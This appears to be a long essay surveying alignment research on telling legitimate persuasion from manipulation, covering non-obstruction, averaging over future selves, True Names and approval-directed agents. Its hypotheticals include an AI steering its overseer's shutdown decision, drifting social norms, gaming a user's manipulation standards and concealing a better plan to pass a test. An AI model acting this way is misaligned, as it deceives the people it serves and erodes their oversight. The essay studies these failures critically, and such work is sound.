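Demski has since suggested a way to train an AI on legitimate changes of mind without first defining them. Developers often have a slow process they trust for revising beliefs, such as months of expert discussion. They also often have a fast AI system that they do not trust in general but that performs reliably on problems with good feedback. They could train the fast system to predict the slow process.

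Suppose a committee spends three months on each of a hundred questions. The developers record its members' opinions at the start and at the end, then train the AI to predict the final opinions from the initial ones. Nobody needs to know the correct answers. For a new question, the AI can immediately predict what the members would think after three months. If the method works, its advice leads people to opinions they would have reached anyway.

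This gives the AI some reason to accept correction. If it trusts the committee, it loses nothing by listening, because further feedback either contains something it had not anticipated or confirms its predictions. However, an AI that talks to the committee can also improve its predictions by making them come true. Demski answers that manipulating the members would make their feedback illegitimate, but the AI has to recognise this. If it wrongly judged honest feedback to be illegitimate, it might reject a correction it ought to accept. Demski regards that as a failure of training.

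Predicting the committee's judgments does not remove disagreement within it, either. If half its members would have reached a different conclusion after hearing the evidence in another order, the AI's predictions will reflect the order the committee happened to use, along with any other arbitrary features of the process the developers chose to trust.

### The selves a person might have become

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mainly explore how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows. Their methods could reveal that someone had tampered with a camera, but probably not that a conversation had subtly corrupted someone's judgment. In an appendix, they suggest another way to protect people from such manipulation, even when neither the people nor their AI can recognise it. This approach relies on manipulation being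 rare unless somebody chooses their actions very carefully.

Their example is a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years after watching it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He has thought about it at length and notices nothing wrong. If the AI consulted only this future self, it would conclude that showing him the advertisement was an excellent idea.

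But beforehand he could have watched any of many advertisements, and he had no strong preference among them. If he had watched almost any of the others, his future self would think a life of making paperclips was bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose averaging over the possible futures that look equally good to him now. This method doesn't require anyone to know how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative.

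A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who admits to low confidence in the interpretation, condenses the proposal into a rule. The AI takes an action only if the person's long-term future selves, across all the actions it could have taken, approve of it on aggregate:

take action A only if the aggregate, over every possible action a, of [approval of A by the future self who results from a] is favourable

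Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely advertisements, each producing a different future self, and each self gives the paperclip advertisement +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. The self who watched it gives +1 and the other 999 give −1. The average is −0.998, so the AI does not show the advertisement. If the AI asked only the self who had watched it, the score would be +1.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a chain of delegates, rather than just the man left to himself for a few years. The man chooses the version of himself from the near future whose judgment he would most like to rely on, perhaps preferring one who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. That self chooses a further one, and so on. Each choice depends on local matters that people can judge, and they can ask an honest AI about the futures it predicts. The final delegate evaluates the AI's actions and also futures other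 than his own, so the AI cannot improve a future's score by making the people in it easy to please.

Small errors at each step could still make the chain go wrong. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices each day affect who they will be the next. A more technical problem is that the AI has to predict how people would have judged its plans if it, or some hostile party, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are not sure that even an honest AI could answer such questions.

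### Cats, dogs and the prior

The paperclip case is easy because almost all the future selves agree. The same commenter describes a case where they disagree. An AI has a long list of experiences it could give someone, each of which would make him care more about cats relative to dogs, or the reverse. Earlier experiences have larger effects, so the order would affect where he ends up even if he eventually had all of them. The first moves him by ½, the second by ¼, and the t-th by 1/2ᵗ. Movement towards cats is positive, and he starts at 0.

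If the AI gives him only experiences that favour cats, he moves by ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on, approaching +1. Giving him only experiences that favour dogs moves him towards −1, and a mixture can take him almost anywhere in between. The first experience largely decides which side he ends up on, because all the later ones together can at most cancel it out. He might sincerely approve of his final position, wherever it is.

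To apply the rule, the AI needs a *prior*, which here means a probability for each action it might have taken. If experiences that favour cats and those that favour dogs are equally likely at every step, his future selves are spread evenly from −1 to +1. Their mean and median positions are both 0, so most reasonable ways of combining their views leave him where he started, and the AI has little room to push him either way.

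Now suppose only one such experience would move him towards cats, by +1, and nothing would move him towards dogs. If the prior makes him equally likely to have the experience or never have it, half his future selves are at +1 and half are at 0. The commenter expects him to end up at about 0.5. The probability of the experience would be lower if it were so strange and complicated that the AI was unlikely to create it, and higher if he was bound to have it unless the AI went to great lengths to shield him.

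| Prior probability of the experience | Average of his future selves | Position of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the prior changes from row to row, so it alone accounts for the differences in the average. At 0.4, the result also depends on whether the AI takes an average or follows the majority. The way we list the AI's actions can also change the probabilities. Suppose the experience is a film, which the AI could show in any of nine rooms or not at all. If all ten actions are equally likely, the film has a probability of 0.9. If we list only "show it" and "do not show it", and these are equally likely, the probability is 0.5.

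In the commenter's version, the person decides how to combine the selves, using whatever process he would be comfortable with when delegating a decision to them. This seems fairer than leaving it to the developers, but an AI could influence the person's choice too. The commenter guesses that the method would give terrible results if extremely intelligent systems relied on it indefinitely with only human delegates. It might work well enough for a while, if people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before the method failed.

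### Approval after brainwashing

Any test based on approval has to deal with people who approve because they were manipulated. Byrnes observes that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed. He concludes that people should ideally judge an interaction before it happens. That rules out the brainwashed person's verdict, but another commenter notes that a fair number of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist.

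The result of Tarsney's test depends on when the imagined reflection begins. If an AI has already made a woman devoted to its maker, she may endorse her devotion even when given all the relevant information and plenty of time. To avoid this, evaluators would have to use the judgment she would have reached from her earlier state of mind, or study similar people who had never met the AI. Tarsney does not specify which. Demski explicitly excludes a brainwashed person's approval, but this requires a way to recognise brainwashing.

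The rule based on many future selves doesn't require such recognition, because the brainwashed self can vote and the others are supposed to outvote her. This works only while brainwashing is rare among the AI's possible actions. Suppose an AI is so charming that 900 of the 1,000 conversations it could have with her would leave her devoted to it. The average approval for making her devoted is then (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or +0.8. She can exclude selves who have obviously lost their judgment, but the rule was supposed to handle influence too subtle for anyone to notice.

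Christiano and colleagues describe a related failure that involves no manipulator. Suppose people reason well only in a certain kind of air, and most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad in ways an observer could not detect. An AI that averaged over every possible atmosphere would treat the mad conclusions as correct and the sane ones as rare errors. They suggest a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. They reject a presumption in favour of whatever would happen by default, because the default may already include manipulation by other parties.

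Averaging may undervalue rare insights for the same reason. If only one of 1,000 possible conversations contains a decisive argument, 999 of the future selves did not hear it from the AI. That does no harm if they would discover it anyway during their long deliberation. But if their final views depend on what they happened to encounter, as with the cats and dogs, averaging discounts a rare insight just as it discounts a rare trick.

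### Between a direct and an indirect definition

Like direct definitions, a definition based on endorsement identifies a wrong, which is that the influence led someone to an outcome she would not have agreed to. To detect this wrong, an evaluator has to work out what people would think in other circumstances, because it can't be found in the AI's aims or messages. Non-obstruction similarly requires an evaluator to work out how well a person would do if she had other goals.

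The two calculations treat changes of goal differently. Suppose the man who heard the pig stories had been saving for a holiday and now gives the money to an animal charity. By the standard of non-obstruction, he has lost out on his goal of taking the holiday, though that result might change if the loss were measured against what he would have done if fully informed. An endorsement test depends directly on whether he would accept his new goal on reflection, so the stories can count as counsel even though he gave up the holiday.

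This makes the approach better suited to people who are still working out what they want, but someone must then decide which of their possible selves are fit to judge. One commenter on Byrnes's essay accepts that the answer has to be circular. On this view, people's values determine which possible futures count as uncorrupted, and what they come to value in those futures helps determine their values now. The commenter looks for a stable point where the two agree. If there is more than one such point, the man could care about pigs at one and take his holiday at another.

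## The view that no useful definition exists

An endorsement test judges influence by a person's values, which the influence may already have changed. Byrnes doubts that any definition avoids this kind of problem. His current guess is that no exact definition of manipulation, empowerment or corrigibility would help anyone build safe AI. He wants a definition for "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, a future system that would learn and plan much as a human brain does, and he offers no opinion on whether a less exact one would be enough for today's language models.

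His standard comes from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) calls a mathematical formulation the *True Name* of a concept if it keeps working as intended however hard someone optimises against it. Most measures fail this test, as described by *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops tracking what we care about once it becomes a target. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity, and heavy lumps when they rewarded weight.

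Wentworth's example of a True Name is mutual information. Suppose a secure device has an internal signal of −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and accidentally broadcasts its square by radio. The correlation between signal and broadcast is zero, because −1 and 1 produce the same broadcast. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the signal exactly, and on average the broadcast reveals 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the designers instead make the mutual information between signal and broadcast zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the signal from the broadcast.

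A developer who trains an AI on people's judgments of which messages are manipulative has the same problem as the designer who checks only the correlation. The judgments may be right about ordinary messages, but training also rewards the AI for manipulative messages that people fail to recognise. Wentworth grants that people sometimes solve such problems without a True Name. Buyers got good nails through competition and reputation long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But people who succeed this way don't know which parts of their method matter, and he doubts AI developers will be as lucky.

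### Tracing a decision back to someone's will

Byrnes starts with how people usually recognise manipulation. In his example, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the press back through Ahmed's decision to what Bob wanted, and conclude that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument. If Ahmed had pressed the button for his own reasons, we would have traced the press no further than Ahmed. We assign blame the same way, so we hold someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank at least partly responsible for the robbery.

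Byrnes claims that we stop tracing an action's causes when we reach a will that we imagine has no cause, and he attributes this to how we perceive other people and ourselves. When we watch a man drink coffee, we cannot predict each movement of his hand, but we can predict that the cup will reach his mouth, and we say that he wants the coffee. The wanting seems to start in him, but if we discover an earlier cause, the action seems less his own. Someone who learns that an empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry, may feel slightly controlled by it. Byrnes thinks this picture of the will comes partly from Western culture, but he doesn't expect other cultures' pictures to solve his problem.

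One commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that we can describe manipulation without mentioning free will. In the commenter's example, two agents, A and H, each have preferences. A tells H falsehoods or half-truths, H forms false beliefs and acts on them, and the result serves A's preferences. Byrnes accepts that a description of a particular case need not mention free will. He thinks this example relies on two ideas he had already considered, that A is aiming at what H will choose and that an observer who sympathises with H would dislike the outcome. He says he discussed free will to prepare readers for the possibility that no definition of manipulation exists. We can be confident that someone could define a sock, even if we have never seen it done, but he doesn't want us to assume the same about manipulation.

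The commenter's description fits Bob's lie well, but not the stories about pigs, which are true and change the listener's preferences. For such cases, another commenter proposes that an AI must get explicit consent before it tries to change people's preferences, though it need only be honest when changing their predictions. Someone who prefers burgers to salads might happily agree to have the two tastes swapped, but would want to be asked. The rule is sensible for a planned change to a single taste. But a conversation about farming can change what someone cares about without either party expecting it, and an AI that sought permission whenever this might happen would have to ask constantly.

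A third reply keeps the idea of tracing an action back but replaces free will with evolution. On this view, persuasion is counsel if it serves the listener's evolutionary fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, and manipulation if it serves the speaker's fitness at the listener's expense. This may help explain why people evolved to care about manipulation, but it is a poor guide for an AI. If the advertisements for baby products persuaded Zaire to have children, they would count as counsel, even though she had never planned to have any.

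### What remains when the causes are known

Byrnes's next premise is that no one has an uncaused will. People's decisions, and even their deepest desires, result from their biology, surroundings and past. If an outside cause were enough to stop a desire from being a person's own, nobody would have any desires of their own.

Several commenters answer that a will can have causes. One borrows a definition from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats. A system controls for something if it acts to reduce the gap between how things are and a target. A person can want something in this sense even if we know exactly how he came to want it.

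Byrnes agrees that a confused everyday notion can have a similar but precise counterpart that preserves much of what people meant by it. He thinks arguing over whether the counterpart is what they "really" meant is pointless. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published a book defending a kind of free will compatible with determinism, and in a preface added in 2015 he wondered whether he should have dropped the term "free will".

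The definition of wanting is precise, but it can't identify manipulation on its own. Suppose an AI brainwashes a man into wanting paperclips, and he finds ingenious ways to make them. He now controls for paperclips just as he once controlled for other things, so applying the definition reveals nothing wrong. Byrnes uses this case against *Vingean agency*, which Demski explored in 2022. On this idea, something is an agent if an observer can predict what it will achieve but not how. The idea resembles temperature, which is useful to physicists because they cannot track every particle. But the brainwashed man also counts as an agent by this test if his plans are clever enough.

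Byrnes also rejects attainable utility preservation, the method behind non-obstruction, because he thinks it assumes that agents are free to choose. The method doesn't seem to need that assumption. A vending machine's parts determine what it dispenses, but we can still work out what it would have dispensed if someone had pressed another button. Similarly, pol(P) describes what a person would do if she had goal P, which can be well defined even if her actual goal and actions were inevitable. The brainwashed man is a harder case for Turner because someone must decide whether to count the man's goals from before the brainwashing or his current ones.

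In the third premise, Byrnes expects a highly capable AI system to learn accurate beliefs and to have desires that attach to concepts that fit the world. The better the system can predict people, the less sense it will make to describe them as exercising their own agency.

Suppose an AI can open a conversation with its overseer about shutdown by raising the costs of stopping or the risks of continuing, or it can say nothing. If it knows little about her, it may expect a 50% chance of shutdown in each case and leave the decision to her. If it knows her well, it may expect a 5% chance if it starts with the costs, 95% if it starts with the risks and 60% if it says nothing. In that case, choosing an option also means choosing the likely result. Byrnes compares such a system to someone who writes interface code or balances a pile of rocks without wondering whether the code or the rocks are being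 allowed to fulfil themselves.

The AI could ignore its forecasts, but on Byrnes's view an AI that does not care what people conclude cannot explain anything difficult to them. Still, his third premise is weaker against some definitions than others. Knowing the overseer well makes it harder for an AI to say that she decided for herself, but not to tell whether a sentence is false. That knowledge should even make Tarsney's test easier to apply, since an AI that can predict what she will do can probably also predict what she would endorse with full information. This does not settle whether those definitions would still work under optimisation.

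Byrnes considers one reason for optimism, which is that people manage to help one another despite confused intuitions about free will, so perhaps an early AGI could go a long way with the same intuitions. A confused intuition can be harmless. For example, the moon seems to follow people as they walk at night, but a NASA engineer who sees it that way could still calculate lunar trajectories correctly. But Byrnes points out that this works because the engineer relies on physics at the office and ignores what the moon appears to do. By analogy, an AGI would plan its conversations with an accurate model of people and ignore the intuitions that the concept of "manipulation" belongs to.

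### Approval and gradual change

Byrnes also thinks that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval, since we tend to use the first for influence that seems good to us and the second for influence that seems bad. This fits his account of free will, because people usually regard a motive they are happy with as their own and an unwelcome one as an urge that undermines them. He observes that people who learn to predict and change what others want generally use the skill fully and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. They buy *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, whose title uses "influence" rather than the less appealing "manipulate".

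An AI could be equally generous to itself. The kind of AI Byrnes has been trying to design would have two main motives, loosely modelled on human ones. It would want people, and perhaps animals, to feel pleasure and not suffer. It would also take pride in respecting people's preferences and following social norms. With only the first motive, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. The second is supposed to prevent this, but Byrnes fears it is too flexible, because people's preferences and social norms can change.

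For example, suppose we rate how far a society lets machines manage people's moods on a scale from 0 to 100, and the norm starts at 10. People accept any proposal within 2 points of the current norm, and each accepted proposal becomes the new norm. After 40 proposals that each raise it by 2 points, the norm is 90, which everyone would have rejected at the start. The AI making the proposals has followed the current norm at every step and classifies its arguments as advice. Byrnes worries that such a change could even be unintentional.

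Comparing each proposal with the original norm would stop the drift. But like Harms's idea of penalising every change in people's values, it would also stop changes for the better. One commenter suggests that the AI should instead evaluate the whole course of events it expects, so that it considers the move from 10 to 90 all at once, without deferring to the future culture's opinion of itself. The commenter adds that an AI might work out in detail how to reach its goal but check for manipulation only in outline.

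Byrnes had considered a similar possibility, that the part of the AI that cares about norms might notice its behaviour gradually shifting human judgment, and object. He says that it also might not, and that he is stuck on this point. He therefore concludes only that he can't rely on the AI to object, and does not claim to have shown that an AI with both motives would end in disaster.

### Clear cases and a natural notion

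Another objection is that Byrnes and those who agree with him make too much of the difficult cases. One commenter thinks some cases are clear, such as a person who consents to therapy or coaching, and objects to a tone that suggests the whole problem is impossible. Therapy may not be the best example, but the general point is right, because plenty of useful concepts have vague borders. People can tell a heap of sand from a single grain, for example, without knowing how many grains make a heap.

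A vague definition of manipulation matters more when a system is looking for behavior that the definition doesn't clearly cover, which is why Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties for manipulation. Wentworth's nail factory could exploit a poor measure even though it was clear what a nail is. Clear cases of manipulation are more useful for evaluating a system that wasn't trained against them, so Byrnes's argument gives evaluators little reason to give up.

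Wentworth himself disagrees with Byrnes about whether a True Name exists. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he argues as follows.

1. A general intelligence probably works by dividing problems into smaller problems and goals into subgoals, and handing these to sub-solvers.
2. One sub-solver might achieve its subgoal more efficiently by overwriting another's, so that both worked on the same thing.
3. If sub-solvers did this all the time, the whole system could not solve complicated problems.
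4. A powerful general intelligence must therefore have some way to keep its sub-solvers from hacking or manipulating one another.

He guesses, more speculatively, that there is a natural solution that different minds would converge on, and that people may already use it without understanding it. He admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive" because it suggests that a notion of non-manipulation exists without specifying it.

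Wentworth had developed a related idea with David Lorell in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025). A man who cares only about baking one cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if he goes out for cocoa powder before baking it, he does mind if the oven melts while he is away. A goal that serves a larger one comes with unstated limits on the damage that may be done in pursuing it. Similarly, a chef making a cake in a restaurant should leave the counter clear and put the eggs where the other chefs will find them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals all come with such limits, with no ultimate goal above them.

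Max Harms (Raelifin) objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and he saw no reason for such an AI to respect people who wanted something else. The reply was that certain limits might protect a very wide range of goals, including other people's. Byrnes groups the proposal with methods that minimise an AI's impact, which he thinks can't separate counsel from manipulation because both change people's goals.

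Byrnes answers the newer argument with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater, which would shrink on the dryer's hottest setting. On Wentworth's account, we need to explain why the part of the mind working on drying doesn't interfere with the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks the mind has no such separate parts. We look at a large painting one area at a time, while the rest stays in the background and affects how we interpret each area. In the same way, someone thinking about the dryer still has the evening in mind, which is the only thing in the plan they care about for its own sake.

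The objection is that people do lose sight of their larger goals, and can become so absorbed in a subgoal that they keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. Byrnes replies that they will usually notice the failure later and learn from it. Another commenter argues that Wentworth's question remains even if the mind does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around his finger as a reminder, but he doesn't consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and more likely to go. We still have to explain why he treats his future self considerately.

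One suggestion is that a subgoal comes with a limited set of possible actions. When we plan a route to the shop, we consider turning left at the lights, but not brainwashing ourselves to want only the shop. This might work for an AI with a narrow task, but it is harder to apply to an AI that gives advice, because it could use largely the same sentences to inform people as to manipulate them.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the notion he expects to find may not transfer to people. Inside a mind, the larger goal determines which changes to a subgoal are acceptable. If the shop is closed, the goal of getting dinner justifies dropping the goal of reaching the shop. But a person working out what she wants from life has no agreed larger goal by which to judge whether a conversation changed her for the better.

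Byrnes makes a similar point about Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He reads Cannell as hoping that an AI would learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself, then apply that understanding to people. Byrnes objects that an AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect its goal, since there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them. It is not trying to discover what it wants. Cannell replies that this is not quite his view, and that an AI devoted to its own empowerment would be dangerous. He also accepts that an AI devoted to *human* empowerment might find that manipulating people is the best way to increase their long-term potential, and thinks that every approach to alignment faces this trade-off.

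### Relying on people's judgment

Developers might still be able to build an AI that does not manipulate, even if nobody can define manipulation. Byrnes considers building one that is bad at manipulation, like a brilliant engineer who can't read people, but expects that a sufficiently capable system would eventually learn to understand people. The more popular alternative is to let people judge what counts as manipulation.

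Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the proposal about averaging over many future selves, developed one version in the 2010s. An *approval-directed agent* does only what its supervisors would want it to do. Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, a set of methods meant to make such agents possible.) Nobody has to define lying or manipulation, since the agent learns what people disapprove of.

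*Act based agents* argues that this approach tolerates some kinds of error well. An AI needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. The argument is weaker for manipulation, because an AI needs a fairly detailed understanding of someone to know which kinds of persuasion she would object to. IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, notes a separate doubt about whether act-based agents differ from agents that pursue a goal. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted approval is still maximising a score. Defenders of the approach can reply that people would disapprove of such maximising, but they then have to say what the agent should do instead.

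Byrnes regards this approach as giving up on a True Name. He likewise finds Demski's notion of "legitimate" changes of mind a helpful label for the complicated things people want from learning, but not an exact definition. For his purposes, relying on human judgment brings back the problem of gradual change, since an AI that learns what is good from human culture can slowly alter that culture.

Seth Herd, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, accepts that there is no sharp line between manipulation and helpful information, but he thinks people can draw one well enough. He proposes an AI whose main motive is to follow instructions. The user tells it not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for her to decide. The AI might tell her, for example, that it likes pink ponies and plans to describe possible futures in ways that emphasise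 how wonderful ponies are. She can allow this or forbid it. Herd does not expect her to get exactly the future she would most want, but he thinks she would get one she liked a great deal.

Another commenter objects that an AI with the goal of producing ponies could steer both the user and her standards. It would look for the method that produced the most ponies among those she would not call manipulation at the time. Viewing this from outside, the commenter expects severe manipulation, even though the user would disagree. The AI might arrange for her never to ask the awkward question, or for someone else to ask it. It could also commit in advance to a plan it could describe honestly without alarming her.

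Even an accurate judge of manipulation can fail. Suppose an AI could present the future to a user in 10,000 ways, 500 of which would unfairly win her over to ponies. She would recognise and forbid 499 of these. An AI that chose at random from the remaining 9,501 would pick the unfair one about once in 9,500 conversations. But if no fair presentation would persuade her, an AI that was trying to win her over to ponies would pick the unfair one every time.

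One of Herd's two answers is that the result may be acceptable. If an honest AI persuades someone to want a future full of ponies, and never does anything she considers manipulative, then she probably likes that future. He says the same about a future devoted to pleasure. This answer relies on her opinion after the AI has influenced her, so it will not satisfy anyone who worries about brainwashing. Herd adds that she would have many chances to object along the way, which should help if the AI's reports cover the influence that matters.

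Herd's other answer is that the objection applies to the wrong kind of AI, one that wants ponies and treats her standards as an obstacle. He has in mind a system that genuinely wants to follow her instruction and uses its whole intelligence to work out what she would consider manipulation. He thinks that expecting this system to find a way around its own judgment is close to expecting it to fool itself. He concedes that an AI trained to share human values would be riskier, because its dislike of manipulation would have to outweigh all its other desires. This makes him more inclined to favour AI that follows instructions.

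The critic replies that ponies stand in for something more realistic, a person giving positive feedback. Developers train AI systems on such feedback, so a system they meant only to follow instructions would probably also come to want approval or something that usually accompanies it. Herd expects the AI to follow instructions if its desire to do so is the stronger of the two. Rewording the instruction would not settle their disagreement, which is about what training would lead the AI to want.

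## What the effects are measured against

Herd would let the user decide what counts as manipulation. Turner's non-obstruction compares how well people can pursue their goals with the AI on and with it off, which seems to require no such decision. It does require someone to estimate what would happen with the AI off, and people have to keep a goal long enough for someone to measure how well they can pursue it.

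### The world without the AI

Turner himself raised a second awkward case, in addition to the friendly AI whose activation accidentally sets off a nuclear bomb. In it, someone turns on a new AI when a hostile one is about to kill everyone. Without the new AI, attainable utility would be close to zero for almost every goal, so if the new AI kills everyone first, it barely reduces attainable utility and passes the test.

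He attributes both results to measuring actual impact. He limits the test to a period such as a year so that the comparison ends before some other powerful AI transforms the world. This helps if the hostile AI is five years away, but not if it is five weeks away.

In a later discussion, Turner proposes using an ordinary state of affairs, such as the early twenty-first century, as the baseline. He calls it silly to compare an AI's effects with what would happen if people left it off, because they might then turn on another AI that destroys the world, and against that baseline the first AI could do almost anything.

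He illustrates the point with a series of systems that each try to get people to click on advertisements. Each one leaves people a little less able to pursue most of their goals. Eventually someone turns on a weak but well-meaning AI, which barely helps. It still counts as non-obstructive because we compare it with a world that the earlier systems have already damaged. People had much more control over their lives before the first system, and a fixed baseline would show that loss.

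A fixed baseline can count losses caused by earlier systems against a new AI. Suppose attainable utility for a typical goal was 100 before the advertising systems and has fallen to 50, and a new AI raises it to 55. Attainable utility is still 45 lower than in the earlier world, but the new AI caused none of that loss. Turner accepts that one AI is not responsible for everything other AIs have done, so someone would have to work out each system's share. Someone must also choose the baseline date. People in the early twenty-first century already lived with advertising and propaganda, so using their world as the baseline treats that amount of influence as normal.

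### When people would have chosen badly

Joe Collman, who also works on AI alignment, objects that people can make serious mistakes even when no rival AI is involved. They may pursue a goal P badly, and may not even know whether P is their goal.

In his example, people want either P or Q but cannot yet tell the two apart, so they follow the same plan in both cases. The plan is excellent for Q but achieves only 40% as much for P. The AI knows of a compromise that would do 99% as well for Q and far better for P. The payoffs below use a scale on which 100 is the most either goal could get, and they assume that the compromise gives P the full 100.

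| | If they really want P | If they really want Q |
|---|---|---|
| Present plan | 40 | 100 |
| Compromise | 100 | 99 |

If P and Q are equally likely, the compromise raises the expected payoff from 70 to 99.5, so people would surely want to hear about it. But once they hear about it, they will adopt it even if they really want Q, because they still don't know that they want Q. They would then get 99 instead of 100. The AI has lowered attainable utility for Q and is therefore obstructive, so it can pass the test only by not telling people about the compromise.

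This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes non-obstruction will rule out manipulation. In this case, the indirect criterion requires hiding information so that people will not change their minds, which is manipulative under several of the direct definitions.

Collman thinks the criterion could also require an AI to take irreversible action. Suppose people are about to commit the whole world, by mistake, to a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. This would disappoint almost everyone, but anyone who really wanted it could hardly do better. A non-obstructive AI must not make the outcome worse by the standard of that goal. If people had time to think, they would come to prefer something better and change course, which would be worse by that standard. An AI that predicted this might therefore act early to make the mistake permanent, while improving the result a little for everyone else.

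Turner replied that he doubted people would end up so committed to one narrow outcome regardless of their goals, because people with different goals would generally find reasonable ways to pursue them. He added that if people pursue their goals badly enough, even a fully corrigible AI will not get them good results. He also said that he meant non-obstruction to explain why corrigibility is worth having, not to be a rule for an AI to follow, just as Kepler's laws of planetary motion are not a method of getting to the moon.

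Collman answers that if we could rely on people to pursue every goal well, there would be no alignment problem to solve. Turner's point about Kepler is a fair defence of what he set out to do, but it limits how others can use the criterion. Developers who wanted to constrain an AI with the criterion would need it to give the right results when an AI acts on it, but the AI in Collman's example does so by concealing a better plan.

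After talking it over, the two agreed that the problem was real. Turner suggested allowing a small loss, so that the AI might have to preserve, for example, only 98% of attainable utility for each goal. It could then explain the compromise, which preserves 99%. It could also let people reflect for a few thousand years before committing, which Collman thinks would probably reduce the attainable utility for any goal by less than 2%.

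But choosing the margin means deciding how much one goal may lose to benefit others. If the compromise gave Q only 95, the AI would have to stay quiet about it, even though P would still gain 60. Collman wants a formula that gives the right margin for any set of goals, but does not know how to write one. Small losses can also accumulate. If we compare each new AI with the world earlier AIs left behind, and each causes the full 2% loss the margin allows, then after 35 of them people can attain only 0.98³⁵, or just under half, of what they once could.

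All this stems from Collman's dislike of any rule that forbids every loss. Such a rule ranks a change that adds 1 to one goal and nothing to the others above a change that takes 1 from one goal and adds 10 to each of the others. He considered telling the AI to maximise the total across all goals, but later decided that this looked nothing like corrigibility. The total can also be high even when a single goal is ruined, as the earlier example with fifty goals showed.

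### Comparing with informed people

Collman tentatively proposed another baseline, in which people have everything the AI knows but not the AI itself:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off, with people knowing all that the AI knows) for every goal P in S

In his example, people with the AI's knowledge would adopt the compromise without being told to, so the baseline is 100 for P and 99 for Q. An AI that explains the compromise meets this baseline, but an AI that keeps quiet does not, because it leaves P at 40. Most people would expect these results.

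The difficulty is that the standard rises with the AI's knowledge. A calculator holds almost no information that its owner could not find out, so it meets the standard easily. But suppose an AI knows how to cure a hundred diseases and manages to explain ninety of the cures. We would have to compare its users with people who know all hundred, so the AI would count as obstructive even though it had saved many lives.

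We could lower the standard by comparing how well-informed people would fare with and without the AI's action. Collman considers this worse. Suppose an AI fills a cabinet with excellent medicines and deadly poisons in identical bottles. People who knew everything the AI knows would always choose medicine, so they would be better off with the cabinet. The AI would pass, even though its actual users would often choose poison. Collman says an AI judged this way could leave us on a "knife-edge between chasms" and blame us if we fell.

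It is also unclear what it means to give people all of the AI's knowledge. They would have to learn it in some order, and the order can matter, as it did for the man who could end up caring a great deal or very little about pigs. Whoever specifies the baseline has to choose a way of informing people that does not itself push them in one direction. That is very close to choosing a definition of counsel. Tests based on ideal reflection require the same choice.

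### When the AI changes the goal

In all these cases each person has a single goal throughout, even if she is not sure what it is. Turner's mathematics requires this. He warns that without a fixed payoff function for each person, non-obstruction may become incoherent as a measure of impact, and we might have to ask instead whether the AI is *trying* not to obstruct people. That would bring back the difficulties of defining what an AI is aiming at.

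Take again the listener who gives his holiday savings to an animal charity after hearing the pig stories. Suppose that by his original goal the holiday is worth 10 and the donation 2, and that by the goal he acquires from the stories the holiday is worth 4 and the donation 12. He spends the money on whatever he then prefers, so he donates if the AI tells him the stories and takes the holiday if it doesn't. Telling the stories is therefore the AI's better option if we score the outcomes by his new goal, but the worse one if we score them by his original goal.

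| Goal used for scoring | AI says nothing and he takes the holiday | AI tells the stories and he donates |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal | 10 | 2 |
| The goal he has when he spends the money | 10 | 12 |
| The new goal | 4 | 12 |
| The average of both goals | 7 | 7 |

Now suppose the AI tells no stories but flatters and isolates the man until he is devoted to the company that made it and gives the company his savings. If the payoffs are the same as before, every number in the table stays the same. A rule based only on these numbers therefore can't allow the stories and forbid the flattery. The rule in the second row would also encourage an AI to look for goals that are easy to satisfy. The AI could score 100 by making the man crave something it can easily supply.

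Turner allows that people may not know their own goals, so he could say that the man cared about pigs all along and the stories helped him see it. Then only the third row matters, and the AI would have let him down by staying silent. But the company could say that the man had always been capable of devotion to it. We would need a way to distinguish discovering a goal from acquiring one.

Another option is to go by what the man now wants to want later. Seth Herd suggested something like this in a discussion with Harms. He said an AI should do what people currently want, which will probably include not manipulating their future wants. Harms answered with a case in which he wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but does not trust an AI to rearrange his brain to bring this about. An AI that acted on the wish might manipulate him into enjoying exercise. Harms thinks a corrigible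 AI should follow his instructions instead, even if his mistrust is unjustified. Herd replied that an AI should ask when someone has such mixed feelings. Both answers give special weight to what the man says, which the payoffs alone do not.

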